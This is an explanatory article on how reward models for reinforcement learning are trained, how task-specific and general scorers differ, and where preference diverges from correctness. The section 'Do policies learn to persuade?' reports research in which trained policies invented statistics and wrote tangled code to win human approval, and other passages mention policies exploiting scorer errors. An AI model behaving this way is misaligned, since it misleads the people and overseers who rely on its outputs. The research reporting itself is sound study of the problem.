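# Task-specific and general reward models: when a reward model needs training data from its own task

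## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model takes a prompt and another AI model's output and returns a score for that output. Developers use the score as the training signal in reinforcement learning, where a language model, usually called the policy, generates its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a faithful summary, and paying people to grade every output of a training run would cost far too much. So developers collect a limited number of human or AI judgements, then train a reward model on them to grade the policy's outputs.

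### One prompt through the loop

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, discuss a word problem that makes a good test case. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and subscribes to streaming services instead, and the task is to work out how much he saves. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for bundling them. The bundle costs 16 dollars, so streaming comes to 26 and Tim saves 34. One solution written by a language model reads well but overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars and ends with 42.

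During reinforcement learning, the policy receives the prompt and samples several outputs, say four. Sampling is random, so the outputs differ, and in this example two end in 34 and two in 42. The reward model takes the prompt with each output in turn and returns a score, say 2.0 and 1.5 for the correct solutions and −0.5 and −1.0 for the others. A training step then adjusts the policy's parameters. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the gradient for this step as the one from ordinary training on text, except that each generated response is weighted in proportion to its reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, first subtracts the average score for the prompt, here 0.5, which gives weights of +1.5, +1.0, −1.0 and −1.5. GRPO also divides these by their spread. The step makes the first two outputs more probable and the last two less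 probable, and training continues with the next prompt.

This loop never compares the answer with 34. If the scores were swapped, the same arithmetic would train the policy to skip the word "each".

The best-known early version of the loop is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters and scored policies of up to 175 billion. They trained it on human comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that came with no human labels at all. What they maximised was the score minus a penalty:

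r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r(x, y) is its score. π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy produces y given x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or declines.

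### Scalar models trained on pairs

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind. To build one, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, where the original would predict the next word. The training data are preference labels, each a record of which of two outputs a rater preferred. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

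P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then lowers a loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. One language model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the rater preferred that answer. Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4 (the scores are made up). The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater had chosen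 the Zuma answer, the loss would have been −log 0.31 = 1.17. The gradient on the gap has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so a training step moves the two scores further apart. When the gap reaches 3, the predicted probability is 0.95 and the gradient has shrunk to 0.05.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same is true of any amount that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such a shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy under a penalty like the one above. The shift is therefore harmless inside the training loop, because training compares outputs for the same prompt.

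This matters more outside the loop. The loss does not make a 1.2 on the president question comparable with a 1.2 on Tim's streaming bill, nor does it justify treating every answer above some score as correct. If all four of the policy's solutions are wrong, one of them still ranks highest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise says that single scores are not probabilities of being right, and that getting such probabilities requires a separate calibration step. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged 0, but that zero is a convention and does not indicate whether an answer is true.

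### Classifiers trained on right and wrong

A classifier learns from correctness labels, which record whether an output is right, on grounds other than a rater's liking for it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern with models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. They had about 7,500 grade-school problems with known answers for training. For each one they sampled 100 solutions from a fine-tuned language model, marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. The loss for one output is the cross-entropy

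loss = −[ c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted probability that the output is correct and c is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. No pair is necessary, since each output carries its own label, and the score has a fixed meaning that a Bradley–Terry score lacks.

A trained reward model can still be badly wrong. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison gave the incorrect 42-dollar solution a probability of 0.999. On a training example, the loss for that prediction would be −log 0.001 = 6.9, compared with 0.1 for a prediction of 0.1. But this was a test problem, so the classifier had no label to learn from. Training labels can also be misleading, because Cobbe and colleagues' method marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

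The loss and the label are separate choices, though researchers often conflate them. Lambert notes that one can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, label the correct one "chosen", and train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on these pairs. That model learns from correctness, but its scores are still relative.

### Generative judges

A generative reward model writes text before it gives a score. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, a fine-tuned language model (Gemma, at 2 or 9 billion parameters) reads the problem and the solution, works through the steps in a written critique, and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". Because a single critique may contain a mistake, they sample 32 and average the scores. In its critique for Tim's problem, the model recomputed the price of the bundle and marked that step as incorrect,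 and the average score was 0.0015.

That is a single example chosen by the researchers. A second example in the same paper is less clear-cut. On a harder algebra problem with an error in the simplification, the classifier gave 0.827 and the critiques averaged 0.438, just barely low enough to count the solution as wrong. The aggregate result is better evidence. When the 9-billion-parameter judge picked among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The judge takes more computation than a classifier because it generates 32 short critiques, while a classifier reads the solution once.

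*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says that judges that compare two outputs are usually trained on whether their final verdict matches the preference label. A judge trained this way learns to write critiques that support the rater's choice, whatever the rater's reasons were. Adding a critique therefore does not by itself make the verdict a measure of correctness instead of preference.

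Opinion on which form is best has been changing. Lambert ranks generative judges below other reward models on the standard tests. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two Chinese models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative judge on tasks that are hard to verify. The judge uses rubrics, which are written lists of points to score. The policy also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge.

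### Where the labels come from

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 outputs per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some of these labellers' rankings predicted the same labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and those of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate of agreement among the humans. In *Preference Data*, Lambert puts a smaller contract for such labels at around half a million dollars. He also cautions that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

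AI raters are cheaper than human raters, and they are used in two ways. In the first, an AI model produces labels and developers train a reward model on them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the standard example, used multiple-choice questions to ask a language model which of two outputs was less harmful, then trained one preference model on a mixture of its answers and human labels for helpfulness. The rest of the process was the same as with human labels.

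An existing language model can also read each output during reinforcement learning and give the reward directly, without a separately trained reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared these approaches on summarisation and dialogue. Reward models trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and using a language model as a direct judge did better than training a reward model on AI labels. But only the approach that trains a reward model has a training set to which developers can add examples from the task. A direct judge relies on its earlier training and whatever the developer writes in its prompt.

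Most correctness labels come from automatically comparing an output with a known answer, called a reference answer, so no human or AI rater has to judge each output. Cobbe and colleagues used problems and answers that people had already written, and labelled 100 outputs per problem this way. The same reference answer can label any number of outputs.

### Checkers, step scores and best-of-n

If a program can compare an output with the reference answer, it can give the reward without a learned model. Such programs are called rule-based checkers and include answer matchers and unit tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends checkers wherever the task allows, because they use almost no resources, return the same score every time and have fewer errors for the policy to exploit. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rewards from rules or verifiers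 the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning.

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one from GPT-4 on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. The model selected correct solutions more reliably than a final-answer classifier. However, *VeriGate* (2026) cautions that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's errors without reasoning any better.

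Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without changing the policy. The policy samples n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Researchers also use this procedure to test reward models, since a better one picks a correct answer more often. Sampling too many outputs can make results worse. With a 6-billion-parameter classifier, Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well.

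### Built for the task, or for everything?

The two OpenAI scorers above both have versions with 6 billion parameters, but they were trained for very different ranges of tasks. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on one pool of preferences to score brainstorming, summaries, fiction, chat and factual questions. Cobbe and colleagues' classifier was trained only on grade-school arithmetic, with about 750,000 labelled solutions. A developer with a new task that no checker covers has to either collect data from the task and train a scorer on it, or use a general scorer and hope that it works well on the new task. The developer also has to decide what information to give the scorer, because either kind needs some way to establish the right answer in order to mark down a fluent but wrong solution like the 42-dollar one.

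## What makes a reward model task-specific or general

Cobbe and colleagues' classifier for school arithmetic is clearly a narrow reward model, and InstructGPT's is clearly a general one. Most newer reward models are harder to place, because people use "narrow" and "general" for three different properties:

- the range of tasks in the training data
- where the criterion sits, meaning the rule that says what counts as correct on a task: in the model's weights, or in a prompt that the model reads each time
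- whether the model receives item facts when it scores, meaning the facts that settle whether an answer to one particular prompt is correct

A developer can change any one of these and leave the other two alone.

### Training range, criterion and item facts

The names "task-specific" and "general" most directly describe the range of tasks a reward model is trained on, which is a matter of degree. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) count a judge trained on all kinds of mathematics as a specialist, though grade-school word problems would be only a small part of its training data.

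*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the criterion. Preference labels usually leave out the rater's reasons, so an ordinary reward model has to infer the rule from the choices, and the inferred rule is stored in its weights. It may infer the wrong rule, for instance that longer answers are better. Even a correctly inferred rule can be wrong for the next application. A customer-service chatbot should be brief and a research assistant should go into detail, so the same two answers to the same question may deserve opposite rankings, but a model with one criterion in its weights ranks them the same way for both. *RewardAnything* instead proposes a judge that takes a written principle as input along with the prompt and the outputs, so users can change the criterion by editing the principle.

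Before that, the usual remedy was more training. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks for the most valuable movies. At a film seminar, that person wants an answer about acting and cinematography, but at a business event they want one about commercial value. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on general preferences and then fine-tuned them on preferences from particular domains, which also puts the new criterion in the weights.

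Item facts are easy to confuse with the criterion. In the word problem about Tim's streaming bill, the criterion is that the final amount must be right, and the item fact is that the amount is 34 dollars. A judge given the criterion but not the correct amount can still approve an answer of 42 dollars if it makes the same mistake as the policy.

A reward model may have facts about the specific item, such as a known answer, for some prompts but not others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model that checks whether the output matches the known answer when a question has a free-form one, but gets only the question and the output for creative writing.

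### Four borderline cases

| Reward model | Tasks in its training data | Where the criterion sits | Item facts when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for school mathematics | One | Weights | None |
| Chat preference model | Many | Weights | None |
| Model that compares answers with references | Many subjects, one operation | Weights or prompt | A reference answer |
| Strong language model given a task's instructions | No reward data needed | Prompt | None, unless the developer adds them |

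The mathematics classifier and the chat preference model look like opposites, yet they differ only in their training data. Both carry a fixed criterion in their weights, and neither sees a correct answer when it scores. (The reference answers behind the classifier's training labels were never part of its input.)

The answer comparer is the hardest to classify. It can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer, which a rule-based checker may miss, and it can do so in physics or in history. It is therefore general across subjects, but it performs only one operation and needs a reference answer. Such models are in regular use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes model-based verifiers for science and mathematics questions that beat a plain answer-matching program by 2.0% on average over 450 steps of reinforcement learning.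 The same developers also use checkers for code, a judge that compares outputs with a fixed reference for open-ended tasks, and a rubric-based judge for research reports.

A strong language model prompted with a task's instructions applies a task-specific criterion, even though its training is general. A paragraph of instructions might be enough to tell it what people want on their task, and those who say a general model "can't know what we want" often have in mind a judge without them. The instructions won't supply the facts about each item, though. On a question of fact or arithmetic, the prompted model has to work out the answer itself, just as the small classifier does, although the larger model is better at it.

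### DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criterion

General reward models differ mostly in how they obtain a criterion for a task they have not seen. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the reward model write its own. Their main model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, starts from Gemma-2, a language model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a prompt with one or more outputs, writes a few principles that seem relevant, critiques each output under those principles, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

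A small experiment motivated the design. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, untrained Gemma-2 picked the better answer 59.1% of the time with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers filtered. The filter kept only principles that had led to the right verdict, so it needed the correct answers and would not work on new prompts. Still, the results suggest that Gemma-2 could apply good principles more reliably than it could write them, and that it was worth training to write better ones.

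Training has two stages. In the first, an earlier DeepSeek model writes three judgements for each labelled example. The researchers discard judgements that disagree with the label, and they drop examples where all three agree with it because those are too easy. For examples that the model keeps getting wrong, they may add the right choice to the prompt as a hint, although some of the critiques written this way skip the reasoning. They then train the judge to imitate the remaining judgements, about 186,000 in total, alongside 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples.

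The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples, with the judge now in the role of the policy. It writes principles, critiques and scores, and a simple program compares the scores with the label:

reward = +1 if the labelled best output has the highest score, otherwise −1

When the judge scores a single output, it is rewarded only if its score equals the label exactly. "Rule-based" here means that a rule determines the judge's own reward, although the judge goes on to score tasks that have no rule. The program checks neither the principles nor the critique, so they improve only insofar as better ones lead to better verdicts.

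At scoring time, the judge can run many times on the same outputs, and the scores are summed. Suppose three runs give Tim's correct and incorrect solutions 7 and 8, then 8 and 5, then 9 and 4. The first run ranks them wrongly, but the correct solution still has the higher total, 24 to 17. The judge writes new principles on each run, so the runs differ in their criteria as well as their arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also trained a "meta" reward model to predict whether a given judgement is correct, and used it to drop the less promising half of the judgements before summing the scores.

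Averaged over four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 69.9 with one run and 71.0 with 32 runs. Adding the meta model to the 32 runs raised the score to 72.8. Without the principles, a single run scored 67.5. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 71.3, and a scalar reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 70.5.

DeepSeek-GRM is much weaker than its average score suggests on one of the four benchmarks, which consists of pairs in which one answer is verifiably right. It got 59.8% there, where guessing gets 50%, and 32 runs with the meta model raised this only to 63.2%. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size, trained on nearly the same data, got 66.7%, though it did far worse on a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9 against 69.0). Giving DeepSeek-GRM the reference answers raised its accuracy on the verifiable pairs to 91.6%. Extra principles and votes had hardly helped because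 the judge lacked facts about the individual items rather than a criterion for judging them.

### POLAR learns to tell policies apart

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to postpone the choice of a criterion for ranking outputs. They argue that every criterion has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so no list of criteria could cover every task. Their method, POLAR, first trains the reward model to recognise whether two outputs came from the same language model, which requires no such criterion.

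The pre-training data are cheap to produce. Take a prompt x and a large pool of language models. One model writes two outputs, a₁ and a₂, and another writes b. The reward model scores pairs of outputs, and training lowers

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but the "preferred" output is the one with the same author as a₁, so no rater is needed. In a shorter second stage, people rank three outputs for a prompt from best to worst. The best one replaces a₁, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

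POLAR therefore always needs a reference output when it scores, and the score measures how closely the policy's output resembles that reference in the ways that mattered during training. Unlike a reference answer, a reference output can be a good poem or a well-judged refusal, and it may come from a person or a stronger language model. It shows the criterion by example, and if it contains the right answer, it also supplies the item facts. POLAR has no separate way to detect a wrong answer in the reference output.

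POLAR has versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. On preference tests, the larger version beat a 72-billion-parameter reward model by 5.8 percentage points on average. On science and technology questions it scored 81.0%, against 54.8% for the best of the other reward models. Each of those models was tested with and without the reference in its prompt, and the better score was reported, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. In reinforcement learning, POLAR-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while the 72-billion-parameter model raised it to 49.6.

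An ablation on another 8-billion-parameter policy gives a rough estimate of how much of this comes from pre-training and how much from having a reference. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, with neither the pre-training nor references, raised the policy's score from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding references gave 60.8, and adding the pre-training gave 63.2. So the new pre-training contributed more than the references did, and about half of the total gain required neither.

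Dou and colleagues also report that the pre-training loss L falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425), so ten times the parameters would cut the loss by about 9%. They fitted this curve on models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss measures how well the model tells policies apart, and only indirectly how well it judges answers.

### RLBFF asks one yes-or-no question

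*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, puts a very short criterion in the reward model's input. The model receives a prompt, an output and a principle such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and predicts whether the output satisfies the principle.

The Nvidia team derived the labels from human feedback in a public dataset of about 40,000 prompts, each with two outputs and paragraphs of feedback from up to three people per output. A language model turned the feedback into principles, each with a yes or no, and cited the passage that supported each one. The team then kept only principles on which the annotators had independently made similar comments. That cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 labels, which cover 1,414 different principles. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority view matched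 the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

The faster version of the model, built on Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, produces one token, and its score is

score = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

For the fluent 42-dollar solution, the model might give Yes a probability of 0.9 under "clarity", for a score of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Under "accuracy of information", it might give Yes a probability of 0.2, for a score of −1.4. (These probabilities are made up.) The same weights can thus score one output well on one criterion and badly on another, which a model with a single criterion built into its weights cannot do.

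On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mainly test correctness, this version scored 83.6 and 76.3, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data scored 78.5 and 68.9. A slower 32-billion-parameter version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 86.2 and 81.4. On the team's own test of principles, which includes clarity and avoiding repetition, the slower version scored lower than the fast one (83.8 against 91.6). Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason give too much weight to correctness even when the principle is about something else.

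Some of the advantage over the Bradley–Terry model depends on a person choosing the right principle. For each category of test question, the researchers supplied the principle that suited it best. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, removing 5.4 points of a 7.4-point lead. The RM-Bench score fell less, from 83.6 to 81.9. Even a well-chosen principle contains no item facts. With "accuracy of information", the model is instructed to check whether the statements are true but isn't given the facts needed to do so.

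### The case for a specialist

A specialist reward model can be small because it only has to be good at one thing. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports on a 3-billion-parameter reward model adapted to Arabic with a small amount of Arabic data and help from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The adapted model beat leading generalist reward models on Arabic comparisons. In Su and colleagues' experiments, 7-billion-parameter judges trained on a single domain generally beat one trained on a mixture of the domains.

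Speed matters because reinforcement learning needs so many scores. Wang and colleagues put scalar models at under 0.1 seconds per judgement and generative ones at over 10 seconds. Scoring four outputs for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, one after another, would take about three and a half hours with a scalar model and about two weeks with a generative one. Developers run judgements in parallel, but the generative model still needs roughly a hundred times the computation. This favours scalar models, but not task-specific ones in particular, since the RLBFF model is fast, scalar and general. That model has 70 billion parameters, however, while a task-specific scalar model can be small because it has no instructions to interpret.

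A task-specific reward model's fixed criterion is an advantage as well as a limitation. The model doesn't use a written principle, so bad wording can't weaken it, and it applies the same criterion throughout the policy's training. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles on every run, so it may judge outputs from separate runs by different rules. But a fixed criterion is only as good as the labels used to train it. If those labels taught the model that long answers are better, it will consistently score longer answers higher.

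### The case for a generalist

A general reward model can be used for many tasks, so they share the work of training it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a single 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts. The policy kept its gains in mathematics and got most of the gains in open-ended chat. Training a reward model on many criteria may also help it judge a single criterion. The RLBFF model restricted to "accuracy of information" scored 2.0 points higher on RM-Bench than a model trained only to judge helpfulness, but 0.5 points lower on JudgeBench. The two models used different principles, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

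The main advantage of a reward model that follows written principles is that it can cover new tasks. A developer can write a principle for a task that nobody has labelled, whereas a specialist model can't be trained until there is data. *DeepSeek-V4* likewise describes its rubric-guided judge as needing only a small and varied set of human annotations. But a model that accepts a principle may not apply it well. When Wang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of RewardAnything on JudgeBench, it scored 62.6, below every scalar model they tried. It picked the right answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, even though the order is irrelevant to any principle.

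The last argument is that general judges improve as language models do. DeepSeek-GRM scored 82.9 on one benchmark with 16 billion parameters and 88.4 with 671 billion, even though the largest version skipped the reinforcement learning stage. The best language models of late 2026 are stronger than both base models behind those scores. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy is its own judge, so improving the policy also improves the judge.

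Task-specific reward models can benefit from better base models, just as general ones can. A developer who has collected labels for a task can fine-tune next year's base model on the same data. The advantage of a general reward model is that it improves without another training run. That matters most when the base model's training data already covers what is needed to judge the answers, and least when the task depends on facts or conventions missing from that data.

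Su and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then train one student model on critiques that it writes itself. The training signal for each token is whether the judge for that domain would have given it a higher or lower probability than the student did. The student recovers most of the performance lost when a single judge is trained on data from all three domains. The developer then has only one general judge to run, but still has to collect training data for every domain.

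## The difference between a preferred answer and a correct one

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people two replies to a user who wanted a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. The first reply said that a language model has no sense of time and offered to explain how to set an alarm. The second promised to remind the user. All seven people found the first reply more open about its limits and the second more direct, but three preferred the first and four the second. Twenty-one language models also judged the pair, and 11 chose the second. RewardBench, the benchmark that supplied the pair, labels the first reply as better.

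A preferred answer is the one a rater picks, for whatever reason, while a correct answer meets the task's criterion given the facts of the item. Here, correctness depends on whether the assistant can send reminders, which the exchange doesn't establish. If it can't, the promise is false, however much a rater likes it. Preference and correctness match when raters can tell which answer is right and choose on that basis, but differ when raters miss an error or notice it and care more about something else.

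In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that judges consider first whether an output follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, a judge should prefer the incorrect answer "Barcelona" to "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. They argue that crowd workers often put style before correctness on hard problems, where checking an answer takes more skill and time than they have.

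### When the wrong answer is the polished one

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one and notice the error 30% of the time. When they notice it they choose the correct answer, and otherwise they choose the more polished one. If the wrong answer is more polished, the correct answer wins 30% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best when its predicted probability equals that share:

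σ(r(correct) − r(wrong)) = 0.3

r(correct) − r(wrong) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

The wrong answer therefore gets the higher score, even though the reward model has predicted the raters perfectly.

More labels of the same kind don't help, because they make the model more confident in the wrong ranking. The correct answer has about a 5% chance of winning a majority of 10 labels by luck, and practically no chance with 100. The standard error of the estimated gap falls from 0.22 with 100 labels to 0.02 with 10,000. Taking a majority vote of five independent raters for each label makes things worse, because the correct answer then wins only 16% of the votes and the gap widens to −1.64.

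Testing the reward model on held-out preferences wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the correct answer is also the more polished one in half of all pairs, and raters always choose it. In the other half, they choose the polished but wrong answer 70% of the time. A reward model that always favours polish would agree with 85% of the raters' choices but pick the correct answer only half the time.

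The calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the errors raters notice from the ones they miss. If raters always catch bad arithmetic but never catch a misread word, the model can learn to penalize bad arithmetic but will still reward a polished solution to a misread question. More generally, if raters notice a given kind of error with probability d, the gap is ln(d / (1 − d)), which is positive when d is above 0.5 and equals 1.39 when d is 0.8.

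For years, researchers have seen reward models favour surface features. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reports that learned rewards correlated strongly with length, and that reinforcement learning on them consistently produced longer outputs. Cao and colleagues report a result closer to the example. They tested their 21 judges, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on RM-Bench pairs that each contained a plain correct answer and a more elaborate, formatted wrong one. The judges picked the correct answer 65% of the time on average, but Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, did so only 29.7% of the time. These judges are prompted language models rather than reward models fitted to a known set of raters, so the cause may be different.

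Correctness labels can mislead in a similar way. Cao and colleagues also asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail, then fitted a weight for each quality to the benchmark's labels. Average accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs rose from 65% to 94%. But the correct answer was the plain one in every pair, so weights against length and formatting could have produced most of that gain without any improvement in finding errors.

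### Do policies learn to persuade?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a policy more accurate or only more convincing. They trained policies with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs.

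The study used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's untimed judgements of answers and arguments. The general one was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two models. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

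| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model, reading | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model, reading | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests, programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained policies invented statistics that sounded authoritative and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy got more answers right and misled people far less often.

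Much of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code behind it, including truncated inputs, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* A policy that doesn't receive the text it needs can't learn to answer correctly, so the main thing it can still learn is to persuade. They reran the reading task with the general reward model. Switching to a newer base model and making the set-up slightly more realistic removed the misleading behaviour, though the policy still learned little. When they also fixed the bugs, the original result reversed, and training greatly improved true accuracy.

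Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. About 35% of the programming prompts were also truncated, which casts doubt on that result, but nobody has shown how a corrected run would turn out. Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The calculation above describes that incentive, but Wen and colleagues' numbers are a poor guide to its strength. In the corrected reading run, training with a general reward model built from preferences made the policy answer questions more accurately.

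### How well judges recognise correct answers

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to test judges on correctness alone. They took hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions that drew both right and wrong responses. This gave 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, a judge can infer little from style about which one is correct.

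GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in 80.9%. When GPT-4o solved the same problems itself, it got 54.6% right. This is almost the same as its score as a judge, probably because a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem too.

The reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and had learned mostly from public preference data. They scored between 59% and 64%. One with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3%, while the language model it started from scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. The scoring method favoured the reward model, however. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the prompted judges in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed each time would score about 25%. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately and would get about 50% by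 guessing. A fairer comparison is with a pairwise judge that the reward model's developers fine-tuned from the same language model. It was also tested in both orders and scored 53.4%. So training on judgements of which answer is better probably teaches a model something about correctness, although part of the gain may come from more consistent verdicts.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a judge that compares numerical representations of the text. Before fine-tuning, the judge scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, which tests whether it can pick the correct answer. That is no better than chance. Fine-tuning on preference data raised its accuracy on held-out preferences by 14.1 points, from 62.3% to 76.4%, but raised its JudgeBench score by only 6.0 points.

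*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests factual accuracy with 475 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the wrong answers are ordinary model errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Two language models independently check each answer, and the researchers keep it only if the two agree. An answer could still be labelled accurate if both checkers miss an error in it. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 (82.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.5%), which were prompted to act as judges. A small model trained on preferences can evidently learn a good deal about such factual errors.

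The same benchmark's Ties test covers questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. People may prefer one colour to another, but that shouldn't matter on this task. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it also earns credit for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. The ranking is right, but switching from green to red raises the reward four times as much as switching from brown to green. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2% on this test, and the best of the leading models scored 90.6%.

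Judges have improved a great deal since then. Cao and colleagues' results from September 2026 include 154 held-out pairs from an expanded JudgeBench, along with the plain-against-elaborate pairs and a set of human preferences on expert-level prompts from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | JudgeBench | Plain correct against elaborate wrong | Human preferences, expert prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 83.6% | 59.0% |
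| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 80.1% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7% | 29.7% | 55.7% |
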